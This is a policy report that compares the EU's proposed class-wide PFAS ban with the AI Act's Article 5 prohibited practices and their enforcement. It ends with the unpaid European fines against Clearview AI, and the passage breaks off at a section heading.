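Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals that contain carbon atoms surrounded by fluorine. The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, according to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*. It lets PFAS withstand heat and repel water and grease, but it also means they hardly break down in soil or water. Manufacturers began making PFAS in the 1940s and now use them in rain jackets, nonstick pans, food packaging, medical devices and computer chips. Scientists have linked some PFAS to cancer and infertility. Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*, reports an estimate that the resulting healthcare costs in Europe are €52–84 billion a year.

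In January 2023 five European countries proposed banning almost all PFAS as a class. A class ban is meant to stop companies from switching to closely related chemicals, as they did after each of the Montreal Protocol's lists, but it also covers thousands of chemicals whose effects nobody has studied.

### From PFOA to GenX

The best-known case of such a move among PFAS is perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which DuPont used for half a century to make Teflon. PFOA polluted drinking water around DuPont's plant in West Virginia and turned up in the blood of nearly all Americans. In 2006 the EPA invited eight leading manufacturers to cut their PFOA emissions by 95% by 2010 and to work towards eliminating the chemical by 2015. The program was voluntary, but all eight joined, so none of them had to give up PFOA while the other seven kept it. All eight later reported that they had met the program's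 goals.

The program covered PFOA, chemicals that turn into it, and related chemicals with longer carbon chains. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a smaller molecule with six carbon atoms instead of eight and an oxygen atom in the middle of its chain. The body gets rid of GenX faster than PFOA, which was DuPont's argument for the switch, but GenX is also extremely persistent in the environment. Scientists found it in the Cape Fear River, downstream of the North Carolina factory that made it, and in 2017 the people of Wilmington learned it was in their drinking water. In 2019 EU authorities classed it as a substance of very high concern. In 2021 the EPA set the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, about a seventh of the dose it then used for PFOA. The agency has since lowered the PFOA dose far below both figures, so GenX may still be less toxic than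 PFOA, but DuPont made the switch long before anyone could have known that.

The program therefore held competitors to the same minimum standard, but only for the chemicals it named. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) reports that companies under EU restrictions, too, commonly replace a banned PFAS with another already on the market. The auditors found that restricting a PFAS takes five years on average. They count about 10,000 PFAS in existence and more than 1,400 in use, so restricting those in use today would take some 350 years if regulators handled 20 at a time. EU law is supposed to keep a chemical off the market until its maker supplies safety data, but the auditors found that this principle has largely remained theoretical for PFAS.

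Banning the whole class avoids that delay but also covers chemicals that may do little harm themselves. The main example is fluoropolymers, the very large molecules that include Teflon. The EU's scientific advisers found limited evidence that fluoropolymers are toxic or build up in living things, but kept them in the ban because making and disposing of them releases other PFAS.

### Two definitions and one refrigerant

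To define the class it would ban, the EU proposal starts from a definition of PFAS that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2021. Under this definition, a PFAS contains at least one fully fluorinated methyl group (–CF3, a carbon at the end of a chain, bonded to three fluorine atoms) or methylene group (–CF2–, a carbon inside a chain, bonded to two). That carbon cannot have hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached.

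The EPA's toxic chemicals office adopted a narrower working definition, also in 2021. It covers molecules with the pattern R–CF2–CF(R′)(R″), where a single bond joins the two carbons and R, R′ and R″ can be any atom or group except hydrogen. A molecule must therefore have two neighboring carbons that both carry fluorine and no hydrogen. In 2023, for a reporting rule, the EPA added some chains with an oxygen atom between two –CF2– groups and some branched molecules with two –CF3 groups on the same carbon.

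The refrigerant HFC-134a has the structure CF3–CH2F. Its left-hand carbon is bonded only to three fluorine atoms and the other carbon, so the molecule is a PFAS under the OECD definition. It does not fit the EPA's pattern. The left-hand carbon can serve as the CF2 part, with the third fluorine as R, but the right-hand carbon would then have to be the CF(R′)(R″) part, and its R′ and R″ are both hydrogen, which the pattern does not allow. Swapping the two carbons does not help, because the right-hand one has only one fluorine. The molecule has no oxygen atom and only one –CF3 group, so it does not fit the patterns from 2023 either.

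| Chemical | Structure | OECD | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | CF3–(CF2)6–COOH | PFAS | PFAS |
| GenX (acid form) | CF3–CF2–CF2–O–CF(CF3)–COOH | PFAS | PFAS |
| HFC-134a | CF3–CH2F | PFAS | Not a PFAS |
| Trifluoroacetic acid | CF3–COOH | PFAS | Not a PFAS |

The last row helps explain why the disagreement matters. HFC-134a lasts about 14 years in the air. Part of it then turns into trifluoroacetic acid, which rain carries into rivers and groundwater, where it hardly degrades any further. A regulator who worries about all persistent substances will want to include both chemicals, while one who worries mainly about substances that behave like PFOA can leave them out. The OECD's definition cannot settle the choice because it is based on chemical structure, not harm.

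The definitions also cover very different numbers of chemicals. About 7 million molecules in PubChem, a public database of chemical structures, meet the OECD definition, though most have never been on sale. Estimates for the EU proposal range from "more than 10,000" in White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) to around 14,000 in CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. The EPA counted about 6,500 under its working definition in 2021.

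The EU's definition is still disputed for a few subgroups whose only fluorinated carbon is next to oxygen or nitrogen in certain ways. The five countries wanted to exclude these subgroups because they expected them to degrade completely, but the scientific advisers found too little evidence for that and rejected the exclusion. Any competent chemist can apply either version, and both leave less room for another GenX, because its designer would have to avoid –CF3 and –CF2– groups altogether and would lose most of what makes PFAS useful.

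### How the proposal becomes law

The EU regulates chemicals mainly through a 2006 law called REACH. Under REACH, a government can propose a restriction by submitting a report on a chemical's risks and alternatives. The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway did this for PFAS. (Norway is outside the EU but applies REACH as a member of the European Economic Area.) They proposed to ban the manufacture, sale and use of PFAS, with exemptions for particular uses.

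Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then assess the proposal. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) examines the hazards, the emissions and whether a restriction would reduce them. The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) compares the costs of the restriction with its benefits. After both finish, the European Commission drafts a legal text and national representatives vote on it.

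The PFAS proposal has moved slowly even by REACH's standards. A 2023 consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, according to de la Flor Tejero's *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (2026), and the five countries took until June 2025 to revise their report. RAC adopted its final opinion on March 2, 2026, and SEAC agreed on a draft eight days later. SEAC adopted its final opinion on November 19, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee supports the ban, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation should follow in early 2027. Meanwhile, as the European Court of Auditors points out, nobody has started any other PFAS restriction at EU level, so the attempt to ban the whole class has delayed narrower bans that might otherwise be in force already.

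The ban would start to apply 18 months after the law enters into force. Most derogations would last another 5 or 12 years, ending 6.5 or 13.5 years after entry into force. If the law entered into force in January 2028, most companies would have to stop in mid-2029 and those with a 12-year derogation in mid-2041. SEAC accepted the two derogation periods for practical reasons but noted that the five countries had chosen them rather arbitrarily.

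The committees disagree about how many derogations there should be. RAC argues that no exposure to PFAS is reliably safe, so it treats every tonne emitted as a risk. It estimates that a full ban would cut emissions over 30 years by 96%, or about 3.3 million tonnes. With the derogations that the five countries proposed, the cut would be 76%, leaving about six times the emissions that would remain under a full ban. RAC therefore recommends a nearly full ban. SEAC prefers a ban with many derogations because it expects some uses to be worth more than the harm they cause.

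### The companies for and against

Some companies gave up PFAS long before any law required it. The clothing retailer H&M removed them from its products in 2013. In 2015 the Danish supermarket chain Coop stopped selling microwave popcorn, whose bags contained PFAS, until a supplier found another kind of bag. More than 100 companies have since joined a campaign by the Swedish nonprofit ChemSec for broad regulation. They have already paid for the switch, so a ban would mostly impose costs on their competitors. That gives them a selfish reason to support it, but a rule that binds every company is also supposed to correct this imbalance in costs.

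Ski racing shows the penalty more clearly. Fluorinated wax makes skis faster, especially on wet snow, so a racer who gave it up alone would lose time to everyone else. In 2019 the International Ski Federation decided to ban the wax for all racers from the following season. It postponed the ban until the 2023–24 season, largely because officials had no reliable way to test skis at the start or finish. In October 2023 the Norwegian racer Ragnhild Mowinckel became the first to be disqualified in a World Cup race under the rule.

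SEAC makes a similar argument about countries. It expects EU-wide action to prevent trade distortions and keep competition fair (Warmington, 2026, *ECHA committees support PFAS restriction*). National bans have made EU-wide action more urgent. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026, and Denmark banned them in some consumer products from July. Companies that sell across Europe may come to prefer one strict rule to a growing number of local ones, as American CFC producers did in the 1980s.

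Most of the organized opposition comes from industries that use PFAS in production or in technical parts. Companies sent 61.6% of the responses to SEAC's 2026 consultation and trade associations sent 25.9%, according to CDX's *PFAS Restriction Moves Closer* (2026). Over 1,000 of the 3,511 comments came from Germany and about 600 from Japan. The German high-tech association SPECTARIS warns in the title of *PFAS-Verbot darf kein Hightech-Verbot werden* (2025) that a PFAS ban must not become a ban on high technology. The industry federation BDI (2026) published a legal opinion that the consultation was too short for such a complex proposal and violated the right to good administration. Opponents could later make that argument in court.

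Instead of a general ban, the German electrical industry association ZVEI (2025) wants governments to control the risks from factories and waste through the laws on emissions, workplace safety and waste. This would spare products that release little PFAS during use, such as a seal inside a machine. But RAC concluded that existing controls are not enough, and it lacked the information to say what emission limits for PFAS factories should be. ZVEI has a better case against banning only consumer products, an approach the Commission has favored. That category includes cosmetics, paint, laptops and washing machines, which expose people to very different amounts of PFAS.

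### Why 3M left alone

In December 2022 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. Its PFAS business had sales of about $1.3 billion a year and an operating margin, before depreciation, of around 16%, so 3M was giving up roughly $200 million a year in operating profit before depreciation. No law required this, and competitors such as Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's fluorochemicals, stayed in the business.

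3M said it was leaving the PFAS business because of the trend towards stricter regulation and changing expectations among customers and investors. It also faced thousands of lawsuits. In June 2023 it agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over 13 years, about fifty times the yearly earnings it was giving up. Leaving did not cancel claims for past pollution, but it stopped new ones from building up. Liability had in effect raised the expected penalty for staying in the business, which made restraint worthwhile for 3M whatever its rivals did.

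3M's exit probably reduced total PFAS production by less than 3M's share of it, because customers could look for other suppliers. Something similar happened after 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA and a related chemical called PFOS. DuPont, which had bought its PFOA from 3M, began making its own in 2002 at the North Carolina factory that later produced GenX, and Chinese companies expanded their production of PFOS. A company can protect itself from lawsuits by exiting alone, but stopping the remaining producers from filling the gap takes a rule that binds them.

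### Imports and laboratory tests

The EU ban would apply to PFAS sold in the EU, including those in finished products, so an imported frying pan with a PFAS coating would be as illegal as a European one. The Montreal Protocol left such imports to separate trade measures.

Limits on PFAS in imported goods do not protect a European factory that uses PFAS to make something that contains none. A chip manufacturer, for example, may need PFAS in its production process although little or none remains in the chip. Without a derogation, a plant in Germany would have to stop, while one in Taiwan could use the same process and sell its chips in Germany. The ban would then move both emissions and jobs abroad. In its draft, SEAC found several derogations for electronics and semiconductors justified or likely justified, and the risk of this shift is a good reason for them.

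Inspectors would also need to find PFAS in imported products. The proposal sets three limits, and a product must meet all of them:

- **25 parts per billion** for any single PFAS that a laboratory specifically looks for, leaving out polymers. RAC notes that current methods may not detect some PFAS at this level.
- **250 parts per billion** for the sum of the PFAS that the laboratory looks for. RAC wants laboratories to break the sample down chemically first where they can, since some PFAS only show up after such treatment.
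- **50 parts per million** for all PFAS, including polymers. Laboratories would measure the total amount of fluorine, because they lack the reference samples needed to identify many polymers.

A targeted test finds only the PFAS that the laboratory is looking for, and a standard EPA method for water and soil covers just 40. A total fluorine test catches the rest but cannot tell whether the fluorine comes from a PFAS. The proposal therefore shifts the burden of proof to manufacturers and importers. If a product contains more than 50 milligrams of fluorine per kilogram, the authorities can ask them to show where the fluorine comes from, with either a laboratory analysis or documents from suppliers. Customs officers would often have to judge documents from foreign factories that they cannot visit.

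A third of the EU's 27 members carried out no targeted inspections for PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors, although the EU had already restricted several of the chemicals. Goods move freely once inside the EU, so an importer can choose a port where nobody checks for PFAS. *Four years later* (2026), from the EEB, a network of environmental groups, calls for more testing capacity and effective sanctions. SEAC considers the ban enforceable as a whole, but only if countries adopt a common approach.

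### Essential uses and the price of exemptions

In 2020 the European Commission promised to phase out all PFAS except where their use is essential to society. This exception comes from the Montreal Protocol, whose members allowed a use of CFCs to continue only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if it had no acceptable alternative. The Commission adopted nearly the same test in general guidance in 2024. Waterproofing on a surgeon's gown could pass if nothing else protects as well. PFAS ski wax fails the first condition even if no other wax is as fast.

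The PFAS proposal does not apply this test directly. The five countries based their derogations mainly on whether an alternative was available, so a trivial use could in principle get one. SEAC objected that this was too simple and wanted to compare the cost of losing each use with the emissions it causes. EEB wants lawmakers to define exactly which uses count as essential, especially where alternatives exist. The committees' treatment of some uses shows how much depends on the method:

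| Use | Proposed derogation | RAC, final opinion | SEAC, March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | 13.5 years | Supports it | Justified, for some risks only partly |
| Active ingredients of medicines and pesticides | No time limit | Accepts it in principle | No case for an unlimited exemption |
| Spare parts | Up to 20 years | Accepts it with controls on emissions | Too broad as drafted |
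| Most medical devices | Mostly time-limited | Does not support it | Justified or likely justified |
| Strings for professional musicians | None | No separate finding | 13.5 years "could be justified" |

RAC could easily accept the derogation for protective equipment because it would add only about 5,900 tonnes of emissions over 30 years, less than 0.2% of what a full ban would prevent. All the proposed derogations together would add about 700,000 tonnes. Some exemptions therefore add very little, and a few large ones probably account for most of the added emissions.

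SEAC said that the decision on musical strings ultimately depends on how much policymakers value culture. Policymakers cannot settle that by measuring emissions, and the same is true of many other exemptions. An exemption also changes who competes with whom. If makers of ordinary cables get 12 more years to use PFAS, a company that has developed a PFAS-free cable loses part of its expected market, and the other makers have less reason to look for a substitute. If lawmakers refuse the exemption, the cable makers and their customers bear the cost instead. Companies that lobby for exemptions know this, and those with the most to lose can pay for the best evidence.

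RAC wants exempted companies to label their products, monitor emissions and draw up a plan for each site that justifies their use of PFAS. SEAC supports the aim but could not say whether these duties are worth their cost, and it considers the site plans difficult to enforce. It also warned that the exemption for recycled materials could help companies evade the ban, much as false "recycled" labels helped CFC smugglers.

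The biggest unresolved exemption concerns eight sectors that the five countries added after the 2023 consultation, including printing, machinery, explosives and military equipment. Neither committee assessed these sectors in detail. SEAC recommended a temporary derogation for every use in them until they are assessed, which gives companies there little reason to speed up the assessment.

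## The practices banned by the EU AI Act since February 2025

The proposed PFAS ban defines the banned chemicals by their structure and then exempts certain uses. Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act instead lists things that companies and public bodies may not do with AI, and mostly doesn't restrict the software that could do them. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first eight prohibitions took effect on February 2, 2025. According to Mondaq, they also cover systems that were already on the market.

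Article 5 is the strictest part of the AI Act, which sorts AI by risk. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems, such as credit-scoring software, if they meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems, such as chatbots, their only duty is to inform people, and they have no duties for AI that poses little risk.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets one law for all member states because, according to its recitals, differing national rules could fragment the market. A member state therefore can't add its own restrictions on AI unless the Act allows it. The Act sets the same minimum restrictions for companies across the EU, and in most respects these are also the maximum.

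### The eight prohibitions

The table paraphrases Article 5, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, in plain language. The examples in the last column are not banned under Article 5, but other laws or the Act's high-risk rules may still restrict them.

| Practice | What makes it illegal | Example outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques distort someone's decisions and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to | Lawful persuasion |
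| Exploiting vulnerable people | The system exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm | Exploitation unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | A score based on behavior or personality leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context | Ordinary credit scoring |
| Predicting crimes by individuals | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Predicting where crimes will happen |
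| Building facial recognition databases | The system scrapes faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | A database built from images collected in other ways |
| Inferring emotions | It happens at work or in education, without a medical or safety reason | Reading the emotions of shoppers |
| Sorting people by biometric data | The aim is to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Sorting people by hair color |
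| Identifying people remotely in real time | Police do it in a public place, outside three listed situations | An authorized search for a missing person |

Most of the middle column describes a purpose, a place or a consequence. The police ban covers only the use of a system, so a company may still sell one. The other seven bans also cover supply, but four of them (crime prediction, scraping, emotions and biometric sorting) contain the phrase "for this specific purpose". None of the eight bans mentions the underlying model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as prohibiting practices rather than technology.

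Two parts of the list come closer to a capability prohibition. The scraping ban applies to a tool because of how it works, whatever its owner later does with the database, and it describes the business of the American company Clearview AI. The bans on manipulation and exploitation can also affect how developers build general-purpose systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a company should not sell any system that is "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way. Chatbot developers should therefore build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against harmful manipulation before release.

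But the guidelines don't define what likelihood is too high. They also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards therefore can't be sure that its rivals have to do the same.

### Emotion recognition, clause by clause

Whether the ban on inferring emotions applies depends heavily on context. Suppose a vendor sells software that reads emotions from faces and voices, and an employer wants to use it on call-center staff. The Act calls the vendor a provider, because it develops the system or puts it on the market, and the employer a deployer, because it uses the system professionally.

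The ban covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service ... or the use" of a system. A provider places a system on the market when it first supplies the system commercially in the EU, for money or free of charge. Any form of supply counts, including a download, a device or online access to a system that runs abroad. Putting into service includes building a system for one's own use, so an employer can't avoid the ban by writing the software itself. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this is in tension with the Act's exemption for research and development, because the guidelines don't make clear when an in-house project stops being research.

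The ban applies to the sale of a system only if it is sold "for this specific purpose," which depends on the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a vendor advertises its software for monitoring call-center staff, selling it is illegal. If the vendor offers the same software for studying how shoppers react to advertisements, this ban doesn't apply to the sale. An employer who then uses the software on its staff breaks the law, whether or not the contract forbids it.

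Article 5's ban on using AI "to infer emotions" doesn't specify what evidence the inference must be based on. Elsewhere, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as faces or voices, and the Commission interprets the ban the same way in its guidelines. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails. The Act also doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a truck may have a camera that warns a tired driver.

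The Act bans emotion recognition only "in the areas of workplace and education institutions." Anywhere else, it is high-risk but legal. In a 2025 consultation, several respondents asked the European Commission to extend the ban to other sensitive settings, such as migration. The Commission declined in its first review of the prohibitions, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Such evidence could hardly have existed, because those rules had not begun to apply. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027. Since August 2026, however, businesses that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

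The guidelines interpret the exception "for medical or safety reasons" narrowly. An employer may not use it to justify general stress monitoring or a system for detecting burnout. A system that qualifies for the exception is still high-risk, and data protection and employment law still apply.

General-purpose systems are harder to fit into this scheme. A voice assistant that can recognize frustration may be useful to a customer service department but illegal when a manager uses it on staff, and its developer often can't tell how it is being used. The European Commission accepts that such a developer may have to rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions. The developer should act if it learns that a customer is misusing the system, but it should not monitor all its customers' activities.

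The developer therefore keeps the capability and gives up only the customers who admit to a banned purpose. This barely affects competition among general-purpose developers, since none of them has to remove the feature. A firm that sells only workplace emotion monitoring, however, loses its whole EU market. The ban mainly puts employers under the same limit, because no employer in the EU may gain an advantage by monitoring its staff's emotions. Enforcement will often depend on complaints from people who may not know that the software is running.

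### Companies abroad and exempt users

A provider outside the EU must obey Article 5 if it puts its system on the EU market or into service there. Providers and deployers outside the EU must also obey it if someone in the EU uses the system's output. For example, if a company in Singapore analyzes recordings of call-center staff in Lyon and a manager in France uses the resulting report on their moods, the ban applies even though the software never enters the EU. The PFAS proposal has no such rule for chemicals that foreign factories use only during production.

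The Act is weaker on exports. Article 5 covers the EU market and use in the EU, so its wording doesn't appear to stop a European company from developing workplace emotion recognition and selling it only to employers outside the EU. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, eventually restricted both imports and exports.

The Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, regardless of the type of organization involved, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can qualify. If a company sells the same facial recognition system to an intelligence agency and to the police, the Act applies to the system, although the agency may still use it for national security. Member states have some room to widen the exemption because they remain responsible for their own national security, but the Court of Justice has ruled that invoking national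 security does not by itself release a government from EU law.

The Act exempts research in two ways. Developers may test banned techniques before they put a system on the market, and scientists may use systems built solely for research. A laboratory can therefore study how people respond to subliminal messages from an AI system. The exemption for development work does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a city that wants to test facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival must follow the Act's normal rules or use one of its special testing schemes.

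People who use AI for purely personal reasons have no duties as deployers. An autistic person may use emotion recognition to understand a conversation, for example, but the company that supplies the software still has to comply. Foreign public authorities are exempt when they use AI under a law enforcement agreement with the EU or its members, if the agreement adequately safeguards fundamental rights. The Act also exempts much free and open-source software, but not from Article 5, so developers can't release a system for a banned purpose even if they give the code away.

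### Fines of up to 7% of turnover

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 7% limit is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits. Member states decide whether and how much to fine their own public authorities, and EU institutions face fines of at most €1.5 million.

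These are the highest fines in the Act, but the expected penalty also depends on the chance of being caught. A company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €70 million. If regulators discovered one breach in a hundred, its expected penalty per breach would be at most €700,000. A large employer might think monitoring its staff was worth more than that.

The Commission argues in its guidelines that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. Heavier fines may therefore deter clear breaches but leave more borderline practices legal.

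### When enforcement began

Sources disagree about when authorities could start to enforce the bans. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gives August 2, 2026. The two dates refer to different parts of the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* makes clear:

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The eight prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | The chapter on penalties, under which member states set their rules on fines |
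| August 2, 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including those on supervision |

Member states also had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. For the next year the Act provided for fines, but its rules on how authorities supervise AI systems and act against banned ones did not yet apply. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission wrote that the enforcement rules for the bans would apply only from August 2026 and that member states were still designating their authorities. It concluded that there was "a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions".

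Since August 2026, three kinds of regulator have shared the job of enforcing the prohibitions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover everything else. A country may divide its share among several regulators. Ireland's draft law of February 2026 assigned emotion recognition at work to its employment regulator and other prohibitions to its central bank, media regulator and data protection authority.

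As of December 2026, no authority is known to have fined anyone under Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum found early in the year that no regulator had announced any action on the prohibited practices. Several websites have since described fines or investigations, but no official source confirms them. By December, formal supervision had existed for only four months, and a first case could easily take longer. The AI Office also prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", at least with developers of general-purpose models, so early disputes may never become public.

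The lack of cases doesn't mean that everyone is complying. For its review, the Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents recorded in an OECD database between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly from news reports. It selected about 30% for closer study. Roughly two-thirds of those, some 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or resembled the banned practices enough to need checking. Some appeared to be clear examples of a banned practice, including emotion recognition at work. The figures show that businesses and governments used AI in these ways, but they can't be turned into a rate of breaches in the EU, because the database covers the whole world and many of the incidents predate the ban.

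The review also considered extending the list, but most member states saw no need to do so this soon. One suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought that existing EU laws covered the risk and agreed only to keep monitoring it. Lawmakers did add bans, effective December 2, 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

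### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Other jurisdictions share the EU's preference for banning uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen others, from Brazil and Kenya to Japan and the United Kingdom. The study included only places without a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, the researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills for rules relevant to general-purpose AI. They found 101 documents and classified each provision from its original text. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

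Of the 127 prohibitions in the documents, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions, and many of the Emirati ones come from ethics documents.

Under Article 5, a regulator who sees a vendor advertising workplace emotion recognition can stop the sale before any employer uses the software. Schwab and colleagues therefore overstate the enforcement problem for Article 5 when they argue that regulators can test a capability before a system goes on sale but can act against a use only after someone has misbehaved. Their argument works better for general-purpose systems, whose advertising need not mention the banned use.

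Detection is a larger gap. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% don't indicate who would notice a breach. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, 30% mention monitoring without naming who must do it, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor. These eight include rules that assign monitoring to Taiwan's police and to an election official in Singapore. The strictest bans do worst, with 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions naming no way to detect a breach. They tend to come from criminal laws, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, or from ethics charters with no enforcement at all. The EU does better than average and names a detection mechanism for most of its prohibitions.

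None of the 127 bans sets a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which the ban takes effect. The PFAS proposal sets laboratory limits, but these bans set no figure for how well a model may manipulate people or help someone build a weapon. The most dangerous capabilities also hardly appear on the list. The team found one prohibition on helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking.

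These figures describe what governments have written down, not what they enforce. The researchers picked the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages don't represent the world. They also excluded military and national security rules, which may contain some of the missing bans on weapons. Each section of a document counts as one provision whether it is a binding law or a recommendation, so a long ethics charter can outweigh a short statute. The categories draw on the AI Act and OECD definitions, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they otherwise might.

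The sample also leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The twenty jurisdictions can regulate what enters their markets, but they can't supervise those developers at home. How much their bans affect a model's design depends on whether the developer changes the product for everyone or only for customers where the ban applies.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

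When the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in 2018, many companies rebuilt how they stored data and obtained consent. They then used the new systems worldwide because running a weaker one alongside made no economic sense. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues summarize a dispute about whether the AI Act will have the same effect.

Christoph (2026) argues that companies can split their compliance with the AI Act by market in a way they couldn't with the GDPR. The model, which is the expensive part of an AI product, can be identical everywhere, while the paperwork around it, such as risk assessments and disclosures, differs. A provider can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum at little extra cost. Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, where EU rules may eventually require changes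 to the model itself.

Iradukunda (2025) starts from that kind of rule. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety measures apply to the model, not to a particular product. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the European version becomes the global one. This applies only to companies that choose to sign.

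The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of rules, and most of Article 5 is the kind that Christoph's argument covers. A vendor can comply with the emotion recognition ban by changing its contracts and advertising in Europe, and keep selling to employers in Texas. The manipulation ban might have effects outside Europe. If a developer trains its model not to manipulate people, users everywhere get the same model. If it relies on a filter or on instructions added to each conversation, it can switch them off outside Europe. The Act doesn't require either method.

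EU rules can also spread when other governments copy them. Outside Korea, the governments in the sample that borrowed from the Act adopted its high-risk category, but none adopted its separate category for general-purpose models by name. Chile's government based a bill closely on the Act, but companies, academics and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that Europe can still set rules for foreign AI companies, arguing that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that the US government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter.

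A rule whose effects spread beyond the EU isn't necessarily easier on the companies that obey it. Suppose a vendor makes a fifth of its sales of a banned feature in the EU. If it can remove the feature only there, it loses that fifth, complying rivals lose their EU sales of the feature too, and the feature stays on sale elsewhere. If it can't, it must either remove the feature worldwide or leave Europe. Removing it worldwide would also protect people outside the EU, but it would put the vendor at a competitive disadvantage there, because rivals that have never sold in Europe could take the other four-fifths of its sales.

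## Facial recognition bans and the providers and police outside them

A vendor with no business in Europe can still build its product from Europeans' data. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, has done this for years with photographs from the internet, and EU regulators have fined it about €100 million without stopping it. Some police officers in American cities that prohibit facial recognition have gotten around the ban by emailing a department in a nearby town and asking it to run the search.

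### Clearview's database and the fines

Clearview's automated programs search social media, news sites and public registers and copy every picture that contains a face. Its software converts each face into a list of numbers describing features such as the distance between the eyes, and stores the list with a link to the original page. When a police officer uploads a photo of a suspect, the software converts that face in the same way and returns the closest matches. By May 2025 the database held more than 60 billion images, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. Clearview sells mainly to police and other government agencies, but the Austrian privacy group noyb notes that Walmart and Bank of America have used it too.

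Under the GDPR, the numbers that Clearview computes from an ordinary photo are biometric data, although the photo itself is not. Companies may process such data only under one of ten exceptions, such as explicit consent, and none applies to Clearview. Regulators could therefore easily identify what was illegal. The table combines dates and amounts from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) and the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

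| Country | Date | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Still unpaid in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | The regulator failed to deliver its decision |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in May 2023 for ignoring an order to delete data |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview called the decision "unenforceable" |

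The EU fines add up to €95.7 million, or just over €100 million with the penalties that the Dutch regulator threatened if Clearview carried on. In April 2025 the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that the company had paid none of the fines. No payment has become public since.

### Why the fines fail

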